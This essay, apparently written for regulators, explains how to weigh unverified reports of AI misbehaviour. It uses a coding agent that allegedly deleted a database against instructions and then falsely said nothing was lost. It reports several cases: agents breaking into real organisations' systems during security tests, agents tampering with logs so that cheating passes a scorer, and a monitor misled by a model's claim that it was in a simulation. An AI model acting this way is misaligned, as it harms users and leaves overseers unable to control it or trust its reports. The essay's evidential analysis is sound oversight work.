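The quickest way to test a screenshot is to look for something that did not exist on its supposed date, such as a model name or menu that the developer introduced later. Experts did the same on a much larger scale against Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unknown inventor. An industry group, the Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), went to court to establish that he was not. The High Court's *COPA v Wright Identity Issue Judgment Appendix* (2024) covers his forgeries in 150 pages.

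In April 2019 Wright announced that bank records would prove he had paid for the web address bitcoin.org in 2008. He pointed out that a bank keeps its own copies, so he could not change them. Two months later he emailed a business associate two screenshots that seemed to show the payment. COPA's expert, Mr Madden, established that the screenshots dated from 2018, when records from 2008 were no longer accessible, and Wright's own expert agreed. Wright then admitted that the records were not authentic, but said that an anonymous Reddit user had sent them to his lawyer, who had since died. Mr Justice Mellor found that Wright had forged the records himself and made up the story about the Reddit user.

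Wright also relied on a blurred black-and-white image of a flowchart of Bitcoin's code, with the date 9 June 2008 on it. Madden traced the image to a PDF, which still held evidence that converting it to a picture had removed. The PDF had its metadata, the information in a file about how and when it was made. It also contained fonts from 2015 or later, and its original title came from an online tool that did not exist in 2008. The file stored the title and the year differently from the text around them, which suggested that someone had added them separately.

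Most forums compress the pictures that users upload and strip out their metadata. An official should therefore ask the poster for the original image file, and preferably for the conversation itself as a shared link or an exported log. A log gives an examiner far more to compare. When Wright offered a new set of accounting records, Madden exposed the false dates by listing the entries in the order they had been added to the database. The times in an agent's log should likewise run in sequence and match those in the records of the database the agent was working on.

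Finding no sign of forgery proves less than finding one. After Madden's first report, Wright produced more documents, nearly all in formats with little or no metadata, and COPA argued that he had chosen them because they gave an examiner less to examine. The experts also had months, thousands of pages of disclosure and a known opponent who had to answer questions in court. An official with only one compressed picture may find no sign of forgery because the picture contains so little information. Missing metadata is also normal in a genuine screenshot, so it should not count against the poster.

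Wright's remark about the bank was correct, although he made it to support a lie. The most reliable way to authenticate a copy is to compare it with a record that the copy's owner could not alter. The official should ask for the original link, the session identifier and the name of the hosting company, which help others find that record. Anyone can type a convincing string of characters, so these details don't prove anything until somebody looks them up.

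### Running the task again

If the poster can describe the task, an official or a contractor can give the same agent a similar one, with a dummy database and the same instructions. A failure to reproduce the deletion is weak evidence that it never happened, mainly because language models' output is partly random, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently.

Suppose the agent wrongly deletes a database in one of every 1,000 runs of this task. Each run then has a 0.999 chance of going well, so the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. For 1,000 runs this is about 37%, so more than a third of testers who ran the task that often would see nothing wrong. For 3,000 runs it is about 5%.

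A thousand clean runs are about 2.7 times as likely if the agent never makes this mistake as they are if it makes it once in 1,000 runs, and 3,000 clean runs are about 20 times as likely. Getting 3,000 clean runs is therefore fairly strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000, but not against a lower rate. If the rate were one in 100,000, testers would get 3,000 clean runs 97% of the time, yet a million customers who each ran the task once would lose ten databases on average.

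Even fairly common misbehaviour is easy to miss. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during security tests. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs across seven models, so anyone who watched one run chosen at random would have had a 92% chance of seeing no such actions. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, so the chance of seeing such actions also depended heavily on which model a tester picked.

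Developers often replace their models, so the version behind a report may be unavailable by the time anyone tests it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. Its researchers recreated part of one incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A tester who had only a newer version would underestimate the fault in the older one. To check the database report, the official would first have to find out which version the colleague used.

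The context of the original session can matter as much. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder of which systems the task covered. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed. In the database report, the colleague may have forbidden the deletion early in a long session, in which case a tester who types the same instruction just before the risky step would be giving the agent an easier test.

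The agent's tools are also hard to reproduce. Its behaviour may have depended on a particular error message, an administrator's password left in a file, or a live database with the same name as a test copy. Anthropic warned that its simulated tools could not perfectly recreate the originals. Its two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. An agent may delete a database more readily if it recognises it as a dummy, so a repeat test can also make the reported behaviour look more common than it is.

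Even an exact reproduction shows only that the agent can behave as the post describes, much as Getty's experiments showed that Stable Diffusion could produce watermarks. The colleague may still have typed the command. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model attacked an outside company's systems, then realised they were real and stopped of its own accord. When researchers restarted the model from points in that run, it continued the attack in most cases. Someone who had only the repeats would have wrongly concluded that the original attack had continued.

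A successful repeat still has some value. The developer can no longer argue that its product is incapable of the deletion, and the post becomes more believable if the fault appears often under the conditions the poster described. The repeat is stronger evidence if it also reproduces an odd detail that a hoaxer was unlikely to guess, such as the wording of the false assurance that nothing was lost.

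### What a company's records can settle

Only a record of the original session can show directly what the agent did in it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how much a developer can learn from such records without any witness. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests. The tests should have been cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left some connected, and in three incidents Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

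The records established which model had acted, what its instructions were, which systems it entered and what it did there. An honest employee of one of those organisations could have testified to little more than a strange login. But the records did not establish why the models had acted. In July Anthropic explained that the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

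The first review had also missed a fourth break-in, from January, because an automated search overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff discovered this in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious as these four.

If the developer of the coding agent replies that it has no record of the deletion, that statement is as untested as the post. It is probably multiple hearsay too, since an engineer may have run the search, a manager may have summarised the result and a press officer may have written the reply. The company has an interest in the answer, and as Anthropic's experience shows, a company can also miss something when it searches in good faith. The official should ask which dates and products the search covered,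 and whether a person or an AI system read the results.

That last question matters because a misleading transcript can cause an automated reader to miss misbehaviour. Anthropic tested one type of monitor on the Mythos 5 incident and found that it would have raised no alarm, because the monitor accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. In the database report, the agent allegedly ended by telling the user that nothing was lost. A search that relied on such closing messages would count the session as a success.

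Outside investigators can correct a company's account or add to it. OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an independent investigation found about 700 agents were involved, when people had previously believed there were one or two. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the investigators' report. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and disclosed how far OpenAI had redacted the report, so readers can judge what might be missing. Records can be unreliable too, because agents may try to alter them. Greenblatt (2026) describes agents trying to tamper with logs to make a scoring system accept their cheating. For a database deletion, the hosting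 company's log is a useful second source because the agent may have had no way to change it.

### Missing records and silence

A developer may have no log for an innocent reason. UK data protection law does not allow companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it, and retention periods differ between companies and products. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no copy of their sessions. A developer can therefore truthfully say it has no record without the official learning anything about the deletion.

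The colleague's employer, which deployed the agent, may still have a local log, a backup or an account with the database host. But writing to the employer could expose the colleague, and perhaps the poster, so the official should ask them first. If the official has no legal power to demand records, the colleague's cooperation may be the only way to get them, because a user can often export a session without the developer's help.

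Privacy can also be a good reason for a company to refuse. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts from its incidents to protect the affected organisations, but promised to publish one with light redactions. An official could ask for only the lines around the deletion, or inspect the log at the developer's office without taking a copy.

If the company offers neither the log nor a reason, the official has to decide whether to hold its silence against it. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Efobi v Royal Mail* (2021). Mr Efobi, who worked for Royal Mail, had applied unsuccessfully for many other jobs there and alleged race discrimination. Royal Mail called two managers who knew how its recruitment worked, but none of the people who had rejected him. He argued that the employment tribunal should have drawn an adverse inference (a conclusion unfavourable to Royal Mail) from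 their absence.

Lord Leggatt treated this as a matter of common sense, not special legal rules. A tribunal should consider whether the witness was available, what the witness could be expected to know, what other evidence there was, and how important the point was to the case. The claimant must also identify exactly what the tribunal should infer. Efobi wanted it to infer that the successful candidates were of a different race and that the recruiters had known his race. Leggatt held that the tribunal was entitled to infer neither, and that even both inferences together would not have required Royal Mail to give an explanation.

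The same considerations apply when a developer does not reply. Suppose the official has supplied a session identifier, the developer's retention period has not expired, and the developer answers other letters but ignores this one. The official could then reasonably infer that the log would not help the developer. That would give some support to the claim that something went wrong in the session, but very little to the claim that the agent had been told not to delete anything. If the official has sent only a copy of an anonymous post, with no version or session identifier, the developer may be unable to find the right record, so its silence is much weaker evidence.

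### The check that would change the database report most

The log of the colleague's session would change the assessment of the database report more than any other check. The colleague is the only source for the claim that somebody told the agent to leave the database alone. A log from the developer, or one that matches the hosting company's records, would show whether that instruction existed, whether it came before the deletion, and who issued the command. If the agent issued it against a clear instruction, the official no longer needs the post to establish those facts. If the colleague approved the command, the main complaint fails, although the agent may still have given a false assurance afterwards.

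Repeat tests cannot settle any of this, and authenticating the screenshot would mainly confirm the agent's closing message. Finding the log requires identifying the session, and the poster and the colleague are most likely to be able to do that. The private message is therefore worth sending even if the poster seems unlikely to answer. If no reply comes and the developer cannot find the session, the post deserves about as much weight as it did when it arrived.

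## When several reports make misbehaviour more likely than not

While the official waits for the poster to reply, other people may post about the same deletion. Each post may be too weak to prove the deletion on its own, but the civil standard applies to all the evidence together. Whether several weak posts together prove it depends on how likely the deletion was to begin with and whether the posters relied on each other.

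### One standard for every allegation

The House of Lords explained the civil standard of proof in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a case about taking children into care. The trial judge could not decide whether alleged sexual abuse had happened. The Lords held that suspicion of past abuse is not enough to support a prediction that a child will come to harm. Lord Hoffmann described the law as "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". If the side that has to prove a fact leaves the court in doubt, the court treats the fact as not having happened.

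Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) quotes Hale's statement that the standard of proof is "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less". That standard stays the same however grave the allegation or the consequences of a finding, although some earlier judgments had suggested that a graver allegation needs a higher one. The UK Supreme Court treated the point as settled law a year later, in *Re S-B*.

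The improbability of an event still counts, as a matter of common sense. *Lioness or Alsatian?* (2008), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, describes an example of Hoffmann's that the Lords cited in another case on the same day. It takes better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was probably a lioness than to show it was probably an Alsatian. Hale pointed out in *Re B* that the setting matters too. An animal next to the open door of the lions' enclosure may well be a lioness.

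Hale also saw "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". A coding agent that wipes a live database does serious damage, but users have reported enough such losses that another one is not surprising. A claim that an agent spent months hiding a plan from its developer needs stronger evidence, because such conduct seems rarer. Once a hosting company's log shows that the database disappeared, the deletion is no longer improbable, and the official only has to decide who or what caused it.

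### Doubts that nobody has proved

The binary rule applies only to facts that a party has to prove, such as the deletion, and not to every doubt about the evidence. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Shagang Shipping v HNA Group* (2020). Shagang had hired out a ship to Grand China, which did not pay, so Shagang sued HNA, which had guaranteed the payments. HNA argued that someone at Shagang had obtained the contract with a bribe. Its only evidence was three men's confessions to police in the Chinese city of Haikou. All three had since retracted their confessions, and Shagang alleged that the police had tortured them.

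The trial judge found that there had been no bribe. He did not decide whether the police had used torture, but he could not rule it out, and this further reduced his confidence in the confessions. The Court of Appeal thought this was a mistake, because he had to ignore the possibility of torture unless someone proved on the balance of probabilities that it had happened.

The Supreme Court disagreed and restored the judgment for Shagang, worth about $68.6 million. Under section 4(1) of the Civil Evidence Act, a court can consider circumstances that nobody has proved to the civil standard. Even without torture, the men might have confessed in the hope of a lighter sentence. The judge could take that possibility into account without finding that it was why they confessed.

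The official can treat doubts about the database report in the same way. The colleague may have invented the instruction to leave the database alone in order to shift the blame. That possibility can reduce the weight of the claim even if the official thinks it less likely than not. However, the Supreme Court referred to reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the fact that people sometimes lie online is a weak ground because it applies equally to every post.

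By the same reasoning, an official can use reports that remain unproved. Hoffmann distinguished between the fact a party must prove and the material that supports it. A court need not find each item of that material proved. Three posts can therefore together establish a deletion, even though the official could not have relied on any one of them alone.

### What each report adds

A likelihood ratio expresses the weight of a report as a number. It is the probability that the report would appear if the event happened, divided by the probability that it would appear if the event did not happen. A ratio of 1 means that the report has no weight, because it was equally likely either way. A ratio above 1 supports the event and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The calculation uses odds:

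odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the official already knows that one of the product's customers had an unexplained outage, and puts the chance that the agent deleted that customer's database at 10%. Suppose also that the deletion would make a post like the database report three times as likely to appear as it would be otherwise.

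A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The first post triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second, independent post of the same quality triples them again to 9 to 9, or 50%. That is still not enough, because the deletion is then only as likely as not. A third such post raises the odds to 27 to 9, or 75%, which meets the standard.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Starting figure | After one report | After two | After three |
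|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 59% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 30% | 56% | 79% | 92% |

An official who started at 30% would think the deletion more likely than not after one post, while one who started at 1% would need five. Two careful officials can therefore read the same posts and disagree, so each should write down where their starting figure came from. Without news of an outage, the starting figure for one company on one day would be tiny. But the ratio for a post that named the company and the day would be much larger than three, because very few people would invent that particular story.

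The section 4 factors affect the ratio. A motive to shift blame, for example, makes a false report more likely, which brings the ratio closer to 1. The confessions in *Shagang* are an extreme case. If the men expected to be convicted whatever they said, and to get a shorter sentence for confessing, they might well have confessed whether or not there had been a bribe.

The Supreme Court also reasoned that the confessions deserved less weight because a bribe made little commercial sense. That was reasonable when the confessions were the only evidence, but an official who uses this arithmetic should count improbability only once. If the starting figure is low because such deletions are rare, the official should not lower the ratio for the same reason.

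Evidence against the event works in the same way. Suppose the developer searches its records after the third post and finds no deletion, a result that is half as likely if the deletion happened as if it did not. The odds, which were 3 to 1, fall to 3 to 2, and the chance falls from 75% to 60%.

The official also has to be clear about which fact the reports support. All three posts might mention the deletion while only one mentions an instruction not to delete anything. If there is a 75% chance that the agent deleted the database, and a 60% chance that it broke an instruction if it did, the chance of both is only 45%. A court usually applies the standard to each disputed fact separately, so it could find both proved. An official who wants to say that the agent probably deleted the database against instructions should also check the combined figure.

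### Copies and common sources

The calculation works only if the reports are independent, meaning that their authors did not rely on each other or on a common source. If the second and third authors copied the first, the chance stays at 25%. They would have repeated the story whether or not it was true, so each copy has a ratio of 1.

Many reports are only partly independent of each other. A second employee may have seen the empty database but read the first post before writing about it, and may have taken the claim about the instruction from that post. If the official gives the second post a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, the chance of misbehaviour rises from 25% to 33%. Three employees who never read each other's posts may still have heard the story from the same colleague, in which case their reports are not independent either.

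A shared mistake is one of the best signs of copying. Independent witnesses can agree on what happened, but they are unlikely to get the same product name wrong. Identically cropped screenshots also suggest a single source. Reports look more independent if each contains something the others lack, such as the agent's message in one and an error page from the same afternoon in another.

Most regulators will receive reports of similar events at different companies more often than several reports of one event. Suppose three users each claim that the agent deleted their own database, and each claim has a 25% chance of being true, so none meets the standard on its own. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are false is 0.75³, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one is true is about 58%. The official could conclude that the agent has probably deleted some customer's database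 without being able to say whose. The threshold question in *Getty* was of this kind. But if the three users were all imitating one viral post, the claims might all be false, and the 58% figure would be wrong.

English courts are reluctant to reason this way. In *R v Adams*, a rape case from the 1990s, a statistician for the defence showed the jury how to use a formula to combine the DNA evidence with the other evidence. The Court of Appeal disapproved, because jurors are supposed to weigh ordinary evidence using common sense and discussion. In *Nulty v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), a civil case about a fire, the same court objected to giving a past event a percentage chance, because the event either happened or did not.

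The objection in *Nulty* is less damaging than it sounds, because the percentage describes how much the official knows about the event. The stronger objection is that nobody can measure the ratio for a forum post, and a calculation from guesses can look more exact than it is. An official can still use invented numbers privately to check whether the conclusion would change if the starting figure were lower or two posts turned out to share a source, but the written decision should give the reasons in words.

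### A study of 183,420 posts

The largest collection of public reports about AI misbehaviour comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for evidence of scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned, as when an agent openly ignores an instruction. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the work.

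The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain either a word related to scheming or an expression of alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. The search collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the obviously irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents.

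A low score means the post is irrelevant, has no evidence or describes what could easily be an ordinary error. A post scores 4 if the behaviour is unusual but an innocent explanation remains plausible. It scores 5 if there is a transcript or screenshot and innocent explanations are less plausible than a scheming-related one. A post needs strong evidence to score 6 and has to be convincing enough to worry a sceptical expert to score 7. The top scores are for severe or clearly strategic behaviour.

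Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored the minimum of 5, 152 scored 6 and 29 scored 7. One, the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, scored 8, and none scored 9. The scale combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the conduct, so a post can score 5 because its screenshot is incomplete, because something about it is not quite credible, or because the behaviour was well documented but minor. The published totals do not show how many of the 516 fall into each group.

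The definition of a 5 resembles the civil standard, since one explanation has to be more plausible than the others. But a court applies that standard after both sides have produced their evidence, while the model had only the post, with no reply from the developer, no log and no answers from the author. A score of 5 for the database report would mean only that the post looked convincing on its own.

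### Whether the posts are authentic

Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify four ways in which a post could mislead them:

- The transcript may be fake, for example a doctored screenshot.
- The transcript may be real but the author may exaggerate or lie about what happened.
- The behaviour may be an ordinary error that looks like scheming.
- The behaviour may come from an experiment, not from normal use.

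The researchers' main protection against all four is the scoring prompt. It tells the model to penalise jokes, advertising and unclear context, to choose the lower score when in doubt, and to assume an ordinary error if it cannot tell error from scheming. These instructions should remove many bad posts, but they cannot remove a competent forgery, which looks like a genuine screenshot. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents and accept that a few reports may be inauthentic. They suggest that anyone who needs more certainty could contact the post's author, and defend the use of imperfect reports by comparing their method with schemes for reporting the side effects of medicines.

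The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts, which they had selected to include examples of each behaviour and posts with no evidence of any. Two human experts scored every post once, and nine language models scored each one three times. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, at 0.77.

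This is good evidence that the model assesses posts much as the experts do, but weaker evidence that it assesses them better. The consensus was usually an average of the two experts' scores, and an average is easier to agree with than one person's judgement. The experts also worked only from the posts and images, so a good fake could have led both them and the model to the wrong conclusion.

A test of 52 posts is also too small to measure a rare error, and rare errors matter here because so few posts reached the threshold. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in 400 of the posts that deserved less, it would have let through about 460 bad posts, more than half of the 895. The researchers read mainly the posts with high scores or particularly interesting behaviour, so they may have left many of the 516 incidents at the bottom of the range unread.

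### How the researchers removed duplicates

The team first grouped posts if the model's summaries of them were worded similarly enough, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups. A second step merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their summaries shared at least some words, leaving 690. A final review of the larger groups split some and merged others, bringing the total to 698. The researchers call this review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

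In the most famous case, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to a user named Summer Yue. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about that event, and the researchers counted them as one incident. Counted separately, they would have made up an eighth of the total.

The review did less well with five posts about Replit's coding agent, which it split into five incidents. By the researchers' own descriptions, one post repeats an earlier report of a deleted database, another follows up a separate case in which the agent wiped a codebase, and a third is a round-up of failures by several companies' agents. That leaves two Replit events. The database held more than 1,200 records about executives and was deleted during a code freeze. Those details match the loss that Jason Lemkin reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began, so the study seems to have counted an old event twice, in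 October and in December.

The second step can also make the opposite error and merge separate events that involve the same product, as it did with six deletions by Claude before the review separated them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their total could be slightly too high or too low, which seems fair. The duplicates matter more to an official investigating one company, because three extra incidents would hardly change a total of 698 but would more than double Replit's count of two.

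Press coverage of the study then produced more duplicates. *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, an entry in the media monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists 15 articles from 27 and 28 March 2026. Seven are in Greek, and two of those have the same headline. All 15 are about the one study, so they add no new observations to the posts on X. The monitor's AI classified 14 as describing an AI incident and the other as only a hazard, on the ground that nobody had reported direct harm.

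### What the rise from 65 to 319 shows

The best-known result of the study is a rise in the number of incidents. The researchers compared the first 32 days with the last 32:

| Measure | First period | Last period | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts left after the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

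The rise is far too large to be chance, and incidents grew much faster than general talk about scheming or complaints about AI. A steady error rate would not explain it either, because if half the incidents in both periods were false, the number of true ones would still have risen 4.9 times. The study is therefore good evidence that people on X posted many more convincing examples of misbehaviour in early 2026 than in the previous autumn.

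It is much weaker evidence that AI models became more likely to misbehave. Developers released several new agents during the study, including OpenClaw, and people began to use agents for more kinds of work. If ten times as many people use an agent that fails at the same rate, they will have about ten times as many failures to post about. An expert quoted by Common Dreams expected aggressive marketing to lead people to use AI for riskier tasks, which would also produce more failures to report. Publicity may also have encouraged posting, since a user who had read about the deleted emails would be more likely to share a similar experience. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention wider use and changes in reporting as possible causes, and say they would need the total number of interactions to estimate how often models misbehave.

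Their statistical checks reduce these problems but do not remove them. They fitted a growth curve to the daily counts, which implied an increase of about 47% a month. When they allowed for the volume of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI, the implied increase fell to roughly 27% a month. Neither adjustment accounts for the number of people using agents.

### Criticism and later figures

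The most relevant criticism predates the study. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts to teach language to apes, which caused great excitement but failed because of researchers' biases, a lack of rigour and uncertainty about what would count as evidence. One of its examples is the famous story in which GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. A screenshot on X can leave out the same kind of human help.

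Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite this paper and offer their study as a partial answer, because their incidents came from ordinary use rather than artificial tests. That addresses the complaint that laboratory scenarios are unrealistic, but not the complaint about anecdotes, since a collection of 698 anecdotes has no control group. They also concede that the more severe harms they found, such as deleted databases, may have resulted from misunderstood instructions rather than a hidden goal. In one of their cases, a user told Google's Antigravity agent to clear a cache and it erased an entire drive, which is a real loss under either explanation.

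*Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a more recent post on the forum LessWrong, gives another reason to check automatic scores by hand. In the project it describes, one standard detector reported dramatic scheming that had not happened, and another missed a model's open response to a harmful situation. The researchers discovered both errors only when they read the transcripts. Neither detector was the one used on the posts from X, so these errors do not show that the 698 incidents are wrong, but they do suggest that it would be worth reading a random sample of the 516 lowest-scoring incidents.

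The Centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of growing risks* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. IT之家's Chinese article *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the exact figures as 306 and 158. Its headline puts the increase at 93.76% and its text at 93.67%. The second figure is correct, so somebody swapped two digits when repeating it.

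July 2026's record of 306 incidents is less alarming next to the original study, which had 319 in its last 32 days. Both are about ten a day. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month, July would have had about 1,900. The observatory may now count by calendar month or use a different method, which would explain how 306 could be a record after 319. On the published figures, though, incidents fell by about half between March and June and then recovered.

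According to Eastern Eye (2026), the observatory has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, mostly from software developers, and believes that the true number is higher. That is very likely, because a user has to notice the misbehaviour, recognise that it matters and post about it on X before anyone can count it. But some of the posted reports may be false, so the total could include incidents that never happened and still be too low.

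### From many incidents to one

The study strongly supports the general claim that AI agents sometimes delete data, ignore instructions and misreport what they have done. Even if each of the 698 incidents had only a 1% chance of being real, and they were independent, the chance that at least one was real would be more than 99.9%. It is less certain that any of them involved scheming, because that depends on how the researchers interpret the behaviour, and a mistaken interpretation could affect hundreds of incidents.

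The official with the database report can use the study to help choose a starting figure. The study makes a deletion by a coding agent easier to believe, just as an open enclosure makes a report of a lioness easier to believe. But the official cannot calculate the figure from the study, because nobody knows how many agents worked on databases in the same months without deleting anything.

A high success rate across the collection also could not prove an individual case. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example in 1977. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid to get in. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, there is a 50.1% chance that this person did not pay, so the claim is more likely than not to be true. Yet most people think the court should reject it, because the organisers have no evidence about this particular spectator. Legal theorists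 still disagree about why such evidence is needed. Similarly, if an audit showed that 60% of the incidents that scored 5 were genuine, a regulator would still need evidence about a particular deletion before blaming a developer for it.

If the poster had also put the database report on X, it might now be one of the 698 incidents. An official who found it among them should not count it as a second report. Its score would come from the same words and screenshot, so the score would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for anyone who had already read the post carefully.

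## What a regulator may do on an untested report

An official can ask the developer about the database report without first believing it. Regulators take many decisions short of blaming a company, and most need much less evidence than a finding, a formal decision that a disputed event happened. English law on tribunals, inquests and professional discipline gives some idea of how much evidence each decision needs and what the regulator has to tell the accused.

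### Freedom from the rules of evidence

Many UK regulators and tribunals do not have to follow the strict rules of evidence that bind a court. The leading case is *R v Deputy Industrial Injuries Commissioner, ex parte Moore* (1965), about a worker's claim for injury benefit. The deputy commissioner had taken account of medical opinions given in other people's cases, and the Court of Appeal accepted this. Lord Justice Diplock explained that such a decision-maker must rely on material with some probative value, meaning that it tends logically to show whether a relevant fact is true, and so may not toss a coin or consult an astrologer. If the material passes that test, the person Parliament has put in charge of the decision determines how much weight to give it.

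A Legal Action Group textbook chapter on tribunals collects other cases on the subject. In a 1979 case, the Lord Chief Justice held that a benefits tribunal could consider all the circumstances "so far as they are probative". In a 1960s case, Lord Devlin called the rule against hearsay a rule of convenience and thought nobody would suggest that acting on hearsay is contrary to natural justice. He ranked the rule that all parties must see the evidence above it, but the House of Lords made an exception even to that rule in the same case, holding that a mother had no right to read every report about her child.

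Diplock returned to the subject in *Mahon v Air New Zealand* (1984), which arose from a public inquiry into an airliner crash in Antarctica. The judge who led the inquiry had accused airline executives of a concerted attempt to deceive him. Diplock held that a finding needs some logical support in the evidence, and that the reasoning behind it must not contradict itself. He added that people at risk of an adverse finding should be told of that risk, because they might have evidence that would prevent the finding. The finding against the executives failed on both grounds.

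Diplock also wrote that the technical rules of evidence form no part of natural justice. According to the Legal Action Group, this "goes too far" if it means that no evidence is ever excluded. The privilege protecting a client's communications with a lawyer applies in informal tribunals too. A regulator can therefore read an anonymous post about a coding agent, but cannot insist on seeing the legal advice the developer took about it.

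The requirement of some probative value is easy to meet, and the database report meets it. The post names a product and describes an event, and it is at least somewhat more likely to exist if the event happened. *Moore* therefore allows the official to take the post into account, but it does not settle what the official may do to the developer as a result.

### The Chief Coroner's advice

Coroners, who investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths, have received more specific advice. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Law Sheet No.4 Hearsay Evidence*, which the Chief Coroner, Judge Peter Thornton, issued in September 2014, states that an inquest is not bound by the strict law of evidence. The Civil Evidence Act therefore does not apply to it directly, but Thornton told coroners that section 4 "provides good guidance" and that they might need to consider other factors particular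 to the case. A regulator that wants to use the six factors can cite this advice as a precedent for using them outside the Act.

Thornton's advice is also consistent with the words "weight (if any)". He said coroners should admit relevant hearsay, including anonymous hearsay, and may then give it any weight or none, provided they have a good reason. He cited *Boyd* and *Welsh v Stokes*, and warned that absent and anonymous witnesses are hard to assess. But he added that a document with an unknown author and an obscure history can still deserve considerable weight.

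Thornton's sample jury direction closely fits the database report. It concerns a supposed email from "a family well-wisher", which reached a witness as pasted text with no sender, recipient or date. He suggests that jurors ask who might have written it, what anybody has done to find that person, and whether the writer had a good reason to stay anonymous. He also suggests that they compare the contents with undisputed facts.

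Most hearsay at an inquest draws no comment. When hearsay is both important and controversial, the coroner should identify it, hear arguments about it and consider whether to call another witness. Thornton warned coroners not to use hearsay "as a short-cut" if a relevant witness is available to answer questions. In the database report, that witness is the colleague. An official who could reach the colleague through the poster should not decide the case from the post.

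An inquest establishes who died, and how, when and where. A coroner may not word the conclusion so that it appears to decide a named person's criminal liability, or anybody's civil liability. The law sheet is therefore good authority for using section 4 during an inquiry, but weaker authority for a regulator that wants to fine somebody. The bodies that discipline doctors and nurses are a closer comparison, because they can end a person's career.

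### Hearsay in professional discipline

In *Bonhoeffer, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council* (2011), the High Court considered allegations that a children's heart specialist had sexually abused boys and young men in Kenya. Most of the allegations rested on the word of one man, Witness A, who had given interviews to the Metropolitan Police. The police had also interviewed the other alleged victims, who denied that anything had happened to them. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, decided not to call Witness A. It argued that testifying would put him in danger in Kenya, although he had said he wanted to testify. By then the police had lost the recordings of his interviews, so nobody could watch him give his account.

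A disciplinary panel spent ten days considering whether to admit the interviews as hearsay. It was plainly sceptical about the danger, but admitted them without reading the transcripts. The High Court quashed that decision as irrational and a breach of the doctor's right to a fair hearing.

The court did not ban hearsay from disciplinary hearings, even when it is the sole or decisive evidence. It held that fairness depends on all the circumstances, above all on how serious the allegation is and how an adverse finding would affect the accused. A panel would need compelling reasons to deny the accused a chance to question the accuser if the charge amounts in effect to a crime, the accuser's evidence is critical, and the accuser is available.

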